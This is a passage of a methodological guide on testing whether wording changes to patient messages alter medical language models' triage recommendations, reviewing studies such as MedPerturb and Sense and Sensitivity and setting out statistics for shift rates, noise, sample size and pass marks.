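General similarity scores can't replace the first step. Gourabathina and colleagues calculated several scores based on shared words and phrases for the summaries in MedPerturb, and considered most of the summaries good. Yet readers recommended somewhat fewer visits for summaries that scored closer to the original (the correlation with one word-overlap score was −0.24). The researchers suspect that a summary can score well while obscuring clinically important details.

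Physician review is affordable for a small test. Readers in MedPerturb took about five minutes per message, and *Sense and Sensitivity* paid US physicians $200 an hour. At those rates, having three physicians read both versions of 60 cases would take 30 hours in total and cost $6,000.

### MedPerturb's students and models

MedPerturb, from June 2025, compares human and model answers to the same edited messages. Gourabathina and colleagues started with 50 cancer cases, 50 forum posts and 100 exam and dermatology vignettes. They edited the gender and tone of the cancer cases and forum posts. For the vignettes, they had GPT-4 simulate a conversation between a doctor and a patient and then summarise the patient's answers. The originals and edited versions totalled 800 texts. Three people and four models answered the questions about self-management, visits and resources for each text.

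The human readers were 36 medical students, almost a third of them in their first two years, although they are described as clinicians in the paper. No student saw two versions of the same case. Agreement among the students was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and tone edits moved the models more than the students, while changes of format moved the students more. Their evidence for the first claim is mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original, $a$, predicts the answer to the edited version, $b$:

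$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

A low value is meant to show that the edit changed many answers, but it can also occur because a model gives nearly every patient the same answer. A model that recommends tests for 98% of patients, and whose answers never change, scores 0.14 bits, while an equally stable student who recommends them for 60% scores 0.97 bits. The models in MedPerturb almost always recommended resources and almost never self-management, so they would have scored low on those two decisions whether or not the edits changed their answers.

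Another result in the paper suggests that emphatic language strongly affected the students. The table shows how often the majority of students agreed with the majority of models.

| Cases | Version | Self-management | Visit | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Baseline | 38% | 82% | 68% |
| Cancer | Hedged | 54% | 90% | 66% |
| Cancer | Emphatic | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Forum | Baseline | 54% | 70% | 52% |
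| Forum | Hedged | 62% | 74% | 58% |
| Forum | Emphatic | 84% | 92% | 84% |

The models' answers on self-management in the cancer cases could not have changed much, so for agreement to rise from 38% to 94%, the students must have stopped recommending self-management to more than half of the patients. That change is reasonable when a patient now says she is freaked out and asks about the emergency room. It also makes MedPerturb poor evidence that people ignore tone.

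The format result is clearer. When students read a summary instead of the original vignette, they recommended self-management over 30% more often and resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations barely changed. However, the new formats also changed the content. One vignette describes a 45-year-old man with a rash and gives the doctor's examination findings. The summary leaves out his age and most of the findings, and adds that he has no known allergies. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the lost information may explain the students' answers. If so, the students were right to change their answers, and the models' stability may be a fault.

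### The September 2026 benchmark

*Sense and Sensitivity*, from the same group at MIT, uses practising physicians and many more cases. Its 6,232 scenarios are original or edited versions of 1,954 cases. These include cancer cases, forum posts, exam vignettes and script concordance tests, in which the reader learns of a new finding and judges whether it makes a planned action more or less appropriate. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add emphatic language or add hedging. Only the cancer cases and forum posts have the last two edits.

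Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, most of them in family or internal medicine, made 7,356 annotations of 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers used the physicians' majority answer to the unedited version as the reference answer for all versions. Five models answered each scenario three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

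The table gives accuracy on the unedited cases and the change, in percentage points, after the edits. The changes cover only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The gender and tone columns are averages of the paper's more detailed results.

| | Baseline accuracy | Gender edits | Tone edits | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
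| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −1.8 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −15.5 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.0 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.9 | −13.6 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 |

The paper's summary table gives DeepSeek's loss on visits as 12.5 points. This appears to be a misprint for 22.5, since only 22.5 is consistent with the paper's detailed results and the mean of −14.2.

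High accuracy is fairly easy to reach on these questions. A program that always gave the most common answer to each question would be right about 84% to 86% of the time, more often than DeepSeek or MedGemma. MedGemma's answers changed little on average, but that stability is of little use when the model is less accurate than this simple program.

MedGemma's accuracy on visits was also 8.5 points lower for female patients than for male ones. After the researchers swapped the genders in the text, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower for the originally female patients, so the stated gender can't explain most of the gap.

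### Are physicians really more stable?

The comparison of +0.8 with −3.6 or −14.2 is weaker evidence than it appears that models are more sensitive than physicians, because *Sense and Sensitivity* kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer didn't change. This selection makes the physicians look stable. In every one of these cases, the majority matches the reference answer both before and after the edit, so the physicians' score can change only if individual physicians disagree with the majority more or less often.

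This restriction is reasonable because if an edit accidentally changes the medical content, physicians may change their answer, and the model should too. Dropping cases where the physicians' answer changed removes some bad edits, but it also removes borderline cases in which the second panel happened to answer differently. It can also keep an edit that changed the facts without changing a yes/no answer. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent.

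Between 9% and 27% of cases failed this check, depending on the edit and the decision. In some of them the majority must have changed by chance, because different physicians read each version. The benchmark has no second panel for the unedited messages to show how often this happens, but on average, two panels of three judging the same message can't reach different majorities more often than two individual physicians disagree. The paper reports 91% agreement on self-management, so chance should change the majority in at most 9% of cases. After the gender swap it changed in 23%, so on these figures the physicians did respond to the edit.

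The paper's accuracy figures lead to a different conclusion. With three yes/no answers per case, physicians' average accuracy against their own majority should be halfway between their agreement rate and 100%. Their accuracy on self-management was 85.4%, which implies that two physicians agreed only 71% of the time. At that rate, chance could explain all the changes. The two figures don't fit together as the paper describes them, so it's unclear how sensitive the physicians were. Asking three more physicians to read each unedited case would measure the noise directly.

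Using the same panel as both the reference and the comparison group creates a further problem. When two physicians say yes and one says no, the two count as correct because they set the reference answer. The dissenting physician might have been right, so GPT-4o's lead of 1.2 points at baseline doesn't show that it is better than a physician. The physicians also saw three worked examples before they began, while the models' prompt had none, and these examples may have helped the physicians apply the questions in the same way.

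The results for all cases avoid the problem of selection. These are the changes on forum posts, averaged over the three decisions:

| | Baseline | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | −4.4 | −4.6 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | −5.4 | −7.1 | −10.1 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | −7.9 | −5.7 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | −13.2 | −12.5 | −14.4 | −13.3 |
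| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | −15.3 | −17.8 | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | +0.8 | −1.8 | −5.3 | −1.6 |

This comparison is biased against the physicians. They helped set the reference answers for the unedited posts, which raises their baseline score, but they didn't have this advantage on the edited posts. Their accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat even if the second panel had read the original posts again. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell twice as much as the physicians' after emphatic edits and almost three times as much after hedging edits.

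### What survives

GPT-4o's sensitivity to tone is the most convincing result. It appears in both comparisons and is clearly larger than the effect of the gender edits, so rewriting the text doesn't seem to explain the loss on its own. Selecting cases by the physicians' answers can't explain it either, because that selection doesn't favour GPT-4o's answers to the original messages over its answers to the edited ones.

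Qwen and DeepSeek lost far more accuracy than the physicians, but it is less clear why. On forum posts, Qwen lost between 12.5 and 14.4 points whichever edit the researchers made. Swapping a patient's gender is very different from adding "really", so the similar losses may come from something all the edited prompts share, which a null edit would test.

The benchmark is also missing many model answers. Five models answering three questions in three runs should have produced 203,625 answers on the exam and dermatology cases, but the benchmark has 149,794. Judging by the confidence intervals, many of the missing answers are baseline answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and MedGemma, so these models' baseline and edited scores don't cover quite the same cases. The gaps are unlikely to explain the large losses, because DeepSeek's accuracy on visits also fell from 85.1% to 58.2% after the gender swap in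 the script concordance cases, which have no missing answers.

These results don't establish how the models in use in late 2026 would behave. All five models in the benchmark are older, and four are open models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Newer models might be more stable, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. Qwen was about as accurate as the physicians at baseline and then lost 13 points. Newer models have to be tested separately, which the published reference answers make fairly easy.

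### Less care or more care?

The errors in the two MIT studies seem to go in opposite directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, edits shifted advice towards less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and edits often made this worse.

Part of the conflict disappears when we distinguish how much care a model recommends from how an edit changes that amount. Suppose 85% of patients need a visit, and a model recommends one to 95% before an edit and 92% after it. The edit reduces the number of recommended visits, but the model still recommends too many. This can't explain the whole conflict, because *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that unnecessary care often increased after the edits.

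The error rate also depends on which patients are in the denominator. The table below shows estimates of how many errors GPT-4o would make per 1,000 patients when judging whether they need a visit. The estimates use the paper's figures for accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of GPT-4o's accuracy on patients who need a visit and on those who don't). They assume that 850 of the 1,000 patients need a visit, which is close to the proportion the paper's figures suggest.

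| | Needed visits missed | Unnecessary visits recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 of 850 (3%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Gender swapped | 62 of 850 (7%) | 42 of 150 (28%) |

The edit added about 35 missed visits and 33 unnecessary ones. Although these numbers are similar, the increase in unnecessary visits stands out more in the percentages, where it appears as a rise from 6% to 28%. *Sense and Sensitivity* emphasises unnecessary visits, while *The Medium is the Message* mainly counts reductions in care, so the two studies could report opposite problems even if their models made similar mistakes.

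In the 2026 benchmark, Qwen recommended less unnecessary care than several other models when deciding on self-management, but it did more harm after some edits. DeepSeek often made both kinds of error. The same type of edit can lead to too much care or too little. In one forum post, the hedged version changed "something somewhat spicy", eaten by a patient with stomach pain, to "something possibly spicy". All five models then recommended a test or referral that the physicians considered unnecessary. In a cancer case, "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", and the patient asked if this was "likely" a side effect. Four models stopped recommending a visit and further tests, although the physicians still wanted both.

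There may still be a real difference between the studies' results, because the edits in the 2025 study tended to remove visits more than they added them. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | *The Medium is the Message* (2025) | *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, two Llama 3 models, Palmyra-Med | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B |
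| Edits | Nine, made by rules or by Llama-3-8B | Four, made by GPT-4o |
| Reference answers | Clinicians' annotations for the original datasets | Majority of three physicians on each unedited case |
| Output | Free text, which Llama-3-8B sorted into decisions | Yes or no to three questions in one reply |

MedPerturb collected yes/no answers from GPT-4, Palmyra-Med and Llama models much like those in the 2025 study. These models also recommended more care than the human readers did, so the newer models aren't needed to explain the high level of care. Whether the change of models affected the direction of the shifts is unknown.

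The output format could matter a great deal. In a side experiment for MedPerturb, Gourabathina and colleagues asked the three questions together instead of one at a time, with the temperature at 0. Between 11% and 21% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the question, which is more than most edits changed in the 2025 study. Conditional advice, such as "see a doctor if it gets worse", also makes free-text answers harder to sort. If an edit makes such advice more common, the program that sorts the answers may record a drop in recommended visits that forced yes-or-no answers would not show.

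The reference answers affect which errors a study can find. If nearly every patient in a test needs a visit, a model has few chances to recommend an unnecessary one. Researchers could check this explanation by scoring the same model answers against both sets of reference answers, without rerunning any model.

Testing the other explanations would require a new experiment. Researchers could take the forum posts and cancer cases that both studies used, apply each study's edits, and give the results to one model from 2025 and one from 2026, asking for both free-text and yes/no answers, for eight combinations in total. If the direction of the effect changes with the output format but not with the model, then the difference in format mostly explains the conflict between the studies.

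## Measuring the change in recommendations

Once physicians have approved the edits, the tester can run the model and count the changes in its recommendations. Several results in the earlier sections were hard to interpret because the researchers did too few re-runs or compared prompts that differed in more than one way. A tester can avoid most of these problems by planning the runs and analysis together.

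### Running the test

1. Fix the setup. Write down the exact model version, the temperature, the full prompt, the answer format and the dates.
2. Run every baseline and every edited prompt the same number of times, each in a new conversation. Mix the order, so that both kinds of prompt are spread over the same days.
3. Turn each reply into a recommendation by a method that people have checked.
4. Store the results case by case, with each edited answer next to the answers to its own baseline.

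*Beyond Accuracy* also recommends keeping the raw replies and the output of any program that judges them, so that others can trace a surprising result. Its own records lack a complete list of model versions.

Some products, such as ChatGPT Health, don't let testers choose the model version or the temperature. Ramaswamy and colleagues could only report that their log listed a version of GPT-5 mini. Five members of their team collected the answers on their own computers. Testers who use a developer's API usually have more control over the model and its settings.

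The original and edited prompts have to be run the same number of times, because combining several runs makes answers look more stable. Suppose a model recommends a visit for a borderline patient in 80% of runs, and the edit has no effect. If the tester compares the majority answer from three baseline runs with the majority answer from three edited runs, the two differ 19% of the time. If the tester runs the edited prompt only once to save money, they differ 26% of the time, and the edit seems to have changed an extra 7 or 8 answers in 100.

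### From replies to recommendations

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 real descriptions of symptoms from an online community, ten times each, producing 9,900 replies. Two researchers read the replies for a random half of the cases and sorted them into emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. Two small language models then labelled all the replies separately. The models disagreed on only 31, which the researchers settled by hand, and the resulting labels matched the human ones in every case. After this check, the researchers relied on the method for the other half.

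The task was fairly easy, because the prompt had asked for one of the three categories. Labels for free-text advice will contain more errors, and their effect on the results is not obvious. If a labelling program gets a yes/no recommendation wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that exactly one of two labels is wrong is $\eta=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. A true rate of changed answers $F$ then appears as

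$$F' = F+\eta(1-2F)$$

With a 3% error rate, a true rate of changed recommendations of 6% on re-running appears as 11.1%, and a true rate of 14% after an edit appears as 18.2%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the difference between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.1, so equal error rates make the edit's effect look smaller than it is.

If the program mislabels replies to one kind of prompt more often than the other, an edit can appear to change recommendations when it doesn't. Suppose an edit makes the replies more hedged but leaves the recommendations the same. If the program mislabels 6% of the hedged replies, compared with 3% of the original ones, the edit appears to change an extra 2.5% of answers. The sample that people check should therefore include replies to both original and edited prompts, and the checkers shouldn't know which kind of prompt each reply came from.

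The labelling model should also not be one of the models being tested. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-4o mini was one of the six models tested and produced 837 of the 900 judgments on whether the models' edited cases were plausible.

### Three rates

Gourabathina and colleagues use three measures, which work for any yes/no decision about care. For case $i$, let $b_i$ be the model's answer to the baseline prompt and $e_i$ its answer to the edited prompt. Each is 1 if the model recommends more care (such as a visit) and 0 if it recommends less. Let $v_i$ be the reference answer, $n$ the number of cases, and $m$ the number with a reference answer.

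The treatment shift rate is the share of recommendations that change in either direction:

$$\text{TSR}(b,e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[b_i\neq e_i]$$

The reduced care rate counts only changes towards less care:

$$\text{RCR}(b,e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[b_i=1,\ e_i=0]$$

The reduced care error rate counts only those reductions in which the patient needed the care:

$$\text{RCER}(b,e)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[b_i=1,\ e_i=0,\ v_i=1]$$

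The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. To remove the resampling noise, the tester runs the baseline again to get new answers $b'$, computes the same rate between the two baseline runs, and subtracts it. For example, the excess treatment shift rate is $\text{TSR}(b,e)-\text{TSR}(b,b')$.

This subtraction can understate the change in borderline cases. Suppose a model recommends a visit in 60% of baseline runs and in every edited run. Two baseline runs differ 48% of the time, but a baseline run and an edited run differ only 40% of the time. The excess is −8 points, although the edit changed the model's behaviour. The edited answers vary less than the baseline answers, so subtracting the baseline's noise removes too much.

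Running the edited prompt again as well solves the problem. If $e'$ is the second set of edited answers, the tester can subtract the average noise of the two versions:

$$D=\text{TSR}(b,e)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{TSR}(b,b')+\text{TSR}(e,e')\right]$$

If the model recommends care for case $i$ with probability $q_i$ before the edit and $r_i$ after it, the expected value of $D$ is the mean of $(r_i-q_i)^2$ across cases. This mean is zero only if the edit changes none of the probabilities, and in this example it is 16 points. With three runs of each version, each case provides nine comparisons between versions and three within each version, and the tester can average over all of them.

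### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 invented cases, all with reference answers, and asks a model whether each patient should see a clinician. The tester runs the baseline version of each case twice and the edited version once, which is enough to calculate the simple excess.

| | Baseline run again | After the edit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 12 (6%) | 28 (14%) | 8 points |
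| Towards less care | 6 (3%) | 20 (10%) | 7 points |
| Towards less care that the patient needed | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) | 4 points |
| Towards more care | 6 (3%) | 8 (4%) | 1 point |

The rows show, from top to bottom, the treatment shift rate, the reduced care rate, the reduced care error rate, and the changes that the two reduced care measures leave out.

Of the 20 patients who lost a recommended visit, 12 needed it and 8 didn't. If 6 of the 8 patients who gained a visit needed one, the edit turned 14 right answers into wrong ones (12 lost visits and 2 unnecessary new ones) and 14 wrong answers into right ones (8 and 6). Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the model now misses six more patients who need a visit and recommends six fewer unnecessary visits.

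In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT got the same score on two runs with unedited messages, but its errors shifted in a similar way. In the second run, it missed fewer emergencies but overestimated the urgency of more non-urgent messages, so that run was the safer of the two.

### Why a weak model can look stable

Of the 45 cases that Kopka and colleagues used, 30 needed non-emergency care, so a program that always recommended that would be perfectly consistent and right 67% of the time. The best of the 22 ChatGPT models tested, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time.

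GPT-3.5-turbo comes close to this. Across its ten runs, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on only 5 of the 45 cases, but it got 22 wrong every time, and all its errors were towards more urgent care. The newer o4-mini-high had mixed results on 20 cases but got only 4 wrong every time. Ranking the two by stability would put GPT-3.5-turbo first, even though its overall accuracy works out at 45%, against 69% for o4-mini-high.

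The same problem affects the three rates. A model that never recommends a visit has a reduced care rate of zero, because there are no recommendations for an edit to remove. Dividing by all cases makes this hard to notice. If a model recommends a visit to only 20 of 200 patients and an edit removes 10 of those recommendations, the reduced care rate is 5%, even though half of the patients who could lose a recommendation did. Testers should report how many patients the model told to get care at baseline, along with its baseline accuracy.

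### Testing the direction

In the worked example, 20 changes were towards less care and 8 towards more. If each change were equally likely to go either way, how often would the split be at least this uneven? An exact sign test treats the 28 changes as coin tosses:

$$p=2\sum_{k=20}^{28}\binom{28}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{28}\approx 0.036$$

For a single planned test, this result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. A tester who tries nine edits needs a stricter threshold, because nine independent tests of harmless edits would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The result does not pass this threshold, since with 28 changes the split would have to be at least 22 to 6.

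The number of tests to correct for is debatable. Gourabathina and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.0056 because they had nine edits, but their main results cover three rates for each of three decisions, which makes 81 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to about 0.0006. The need for this stricter threshold depends on whether they treat each figure as a separate finding or only ask if the edits matter in general.

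Ramaswamy and colleagues used the Holm method, which controls false positives as well as Bonferroni does but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest of eight $p$-values by eight, the next by seven, and so on, stopping at the first that is not significant after this adjustment. Their second-smallest value rose from 0.109 to 0.76.

Even if an edit clearly causes more patients to lose a visit recommendation than gain one, that doesn't show that the model took the edit as a sign of milder illness. If a model recommends a visit to 170 of 200 patients and an edit reverses a random tenth of the answers, about 17 patients will lose the recommendation and 3 will gain one. Random changes affect the patients who lose a recommendation just as much, but may need a different remedy.

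### Testing the excess

The sign test uses only the direction of the changes, so it can't show whether the edit caused more changes than re-running did. To determine that, the tester needs to know how many cases changed both times, in addition to the totals of 12 and 28.

Suppose 7 cases changed both times, probably because they were borderline. Then 21 cases changed only after the edit and 5 only on re-running. McNemar's test, which applies the coin-toss calculation to these 26 cases, gives a $p$-value of 0.0025, so the excess passes the corrected threshold even though the direction didn't. If no case had changed both times, the comparison would be 28 against 12, and the $p$-value of 0.017 would fail. The totals are the same in both situations, so each edited case has to be compared with its own baseline.

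A bootstrap gives a range for the excess and tests whether it differs from zero. The tester draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each case's three answers together. The tester then calculates the excess and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. With 7 cases in common, it runs from about 3 to 13 points.

The two methods can disagree when the evidence is borderline. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a Qwen model that had asked for more information received either a relevant fact or a random one in 105 matched situations. It then made a decision in 71 situations with the relevant fact and 60 with the random one. The bootstrap interval for this difference, 0.95 to 20.00 percentage points, excludes zero, but McNemar's test gives a $p$-value of 0.052. Naming the main test beforehand keeps a tester from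 choosing whichever gives the more favorable result. The relevant fact hardly improved the quality of the decisions, since 6 of the 11 extra ones were right and 5 were wrong.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a tester runs 200 independent cases and finds no harmful changes. If the true rate were 1.5%, a test of this size would find none about 5% of the time, because $0.985^{200}\approx 0.05$. The tester can therefore rule out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For $n$ independent cases with no harmful changes, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

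Lower rates can still matter. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures from January 2026 reported by Medical Economics. If one in 10,000 of them lost necessary care because of how they worded a message, that would be 4,000 people a day. To rule out such a rate, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a harmful change. Few could run that many, so it makes sense to concentrate on the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

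Many tests also have too few cases to detect a difference. A tester would need about 260 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point excess in the worked example at the corrected threshold, assuming that 7 in 200 cases again change both times. Detecting a 4-point excess would take more than 1,000 cases if a similar share of cases changed only once.

These figures assume independent cases, and many versions of one scenario are not independent. If a model misjudges an asthma attack, it will probably misjudge it whether the patient is a man or a woman. For $n$ answers with $k$ versions of each scenario, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

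$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). Ten scenarios in 20 versions each give 200 answers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those answers provide about as much information as 19 independent cases, and finding no harmful changes would rule out only rates of harmful change above 15%.

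The 51.6% undertriage rate in the ChatGPT Health study comes from 64 answers to two scenarios. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval from 39% to 64%, but a bootstrap that draws whole scenarios can produce only three results: 16% (ketoacidosis twice), 52% (one of each) or 88% (asthma twice). The supplement also lists overtriage in 96.9% of answers about digestive complaints, but all 32 of those answers concern one young adult with rectal bleeding. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore warn against comparing results across areas of medicine.

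### How consistent current models are

Resampling noise varies so much between models that testers can't reuse a figure from an earlier study. The table shows the agreement (kappa) among ten runs of the same prompt in the study by Kopka and colleagues, who used the default temperature of 1. They tested GPT-5 in October 2025 and the other two models in January 2026.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
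|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

All three models were more consistent without reasoning. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, an account of the study, reports that GPT-5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 42% of the cases. A tester who ran each prompt once on GPT-5 could easily mistake this variation for the effect of an edit.

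GPT-5.2 is more consistent, but again this does not make it accurate. With reasoning, it made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Its accuracy was about 52%, lower than that of the program that always recommends non-emergency care, which was correct for two thirds of the cases. Only two cases were emergencies, so the results provide little evidence of how safely these models handle dangerous illness.

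Kopka and colleagues also tried combining the ten answers to each prompt. Choosing the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 points on average, choosing the majority answer made almost no difference, and choosing the most urgent answer lowered accuracy by 6 points. The least urgent answer helped because nearly all errors in this set of cases were overtriage. But with GPT-5, this rule would have missed at least one of the two emergencies in each setting, because the model recommended emergency care in only 17 or 18 of its 20 runs on them. HealthCapital notes that the researchers don't recommend the rule to users.

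Repeating the same prompt can change the answers more than rewording it does. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, an older test of ChatGPT 4.0, repetition accounted for 14% of the variation in the answers, and changes in wording accounted for 4.2%.

### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The baseline and edited prompts differ in more than the edit | A null edit changes more answers than re-running does |
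| The labelling program makes more errors on one kind of reply | People who don't know which prompt a reply came from disagree with the program more often for one version |
| A forced choice hides conditional advice | The explanation recommends something more urgent than the chosen letter |
| The developer updates the model during the test | Baseline answers from the first and last days differ more than answers from the same day |

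The ChatGPT Health prompts contain two examples of the first fault. They gave the race of Black patients but not of white patients. The prompt without test results also began with a request for help with "what these results might mean". This puzzling request could account for some of the difference that Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute to objective findings. Both problems are in the templates, so a null edit wouldn't reveal them, and someone also has to read a few finished pairs of prompts side by side.

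The same study contains an example of the third fault. For one patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health chose the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but its explanation also advised seeking emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. The letter was wrong because this patient already needed emergency care, but a patient who read the explanation would have been somewhat safer than the letter suggests. If an edit adds or removes such a warning without changing the letter, all three rates will be zero. A second label for conditional advice would record the change.

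Silent updates are hardest to rule out in consumer products. Pulse reports that OpenAI continuously updates the model behind ChatGPT Health. If a tester ran all the baselines on Monday and the edited prompts on Thursday, any change in recommendations caused by an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of the edit. The tester can avoid this by running both kinds of prompt every day.

### Setting a pass mark

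Testers should write down the pass mark before the test, because they could justify almost any model if they set it after seeing the results. The pass mark should weight errors by the harm they could do. Raw counts can mislead because minor problems are usually the most common. The automated judge in *Beyond Accuracy* flagged 3,128 signs of stereotyping, but only 24 were labelled "clinically dangerous", so a model could halve its total without removing any of those 24.

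One way to include harm is to have clinicians give each kind of error a weight $w$, with zero for a right answer. The change in harm per case is

$$\Delta H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w(e_i,v_i)-w(b_i,v_i)\right]$$

In the worked example, the edit added six missed visits and removed six unnecessary ones. If a missed visit counts as 10 points and an unnecessary visit as 1, harm rises by 60 − 6 = 54 points, or 0.27 per case, although accuracy hasn't changed. The exact weights are a matter of judgment, but harm rises here under any weights that treat missed care as worse than unnecessary care. This measure needs no subtraction for noise, because re-running a prompt is as likely to remove an error as to add one, but it still needs a bootstrap confidence interval.

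A model should pass only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. Otherwise, a small test would be easier to pass than a large one because it is less likely to detect a problem. Suppose the limit for emergencies wrongly downgraded after an edit is 1%. A model with no such errors in 200 independent emergencies would not pass, because the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. It would pass with no errors in 300 emergencies, or with one error in about 475.

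The weighted score also needs a separate limit on the worst errors, so that a model can't make up for missed emergencies by avoiding many unnecessary appointments. The baseline answers need their own minimum standard, because otherwise a model that always gives the same bad advice would pass.

### Hidden edits and retesting

Developers who know which edits a test uses can stop those edits from affecting the model without making it less sensitive to others. Removing extra spaces from every message, for instance, would erase that edit's effect but leave the model just as sensitive to a misspelt drug name. The tester should publish some edits as examples and keep others hidden, including some of a different kind. The hidden edits should also use different cases, because a developer may have trained the model on the published ones. If the excess is 1 point for the published edits and 6 for the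 hidden ones, the improvement is mostly specific to the published set. Sending hidden prompts to a company's servers may reveal them, so the tester has to replace some after each round.

*Beyond Accuracy* recommends repeating the evaluation whenever the model, the prompt, the document search or the settings change. A newer version isn't necessarily better. For example, o1-mini, the most accurate model in the study by Kopka and colleagues, was older than GPT-5.2. An update can also change the resampling noise, as it did across the three versions of GPT-5, so each retest needs new baseline runs. If the tester saved the old replies, reusing the same cases allows a paired comparison even if the old model is no longer available.

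Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health at one point in time and plan to evaluate updated versions. If a product changes without notice, a clinic could run 50 unedited cases every week and compare the answers with those from the last full test. If clearly more answers differ than normally do between repeated runs, the clinic should repeat the full test, even if the developer hasn't announced an update.
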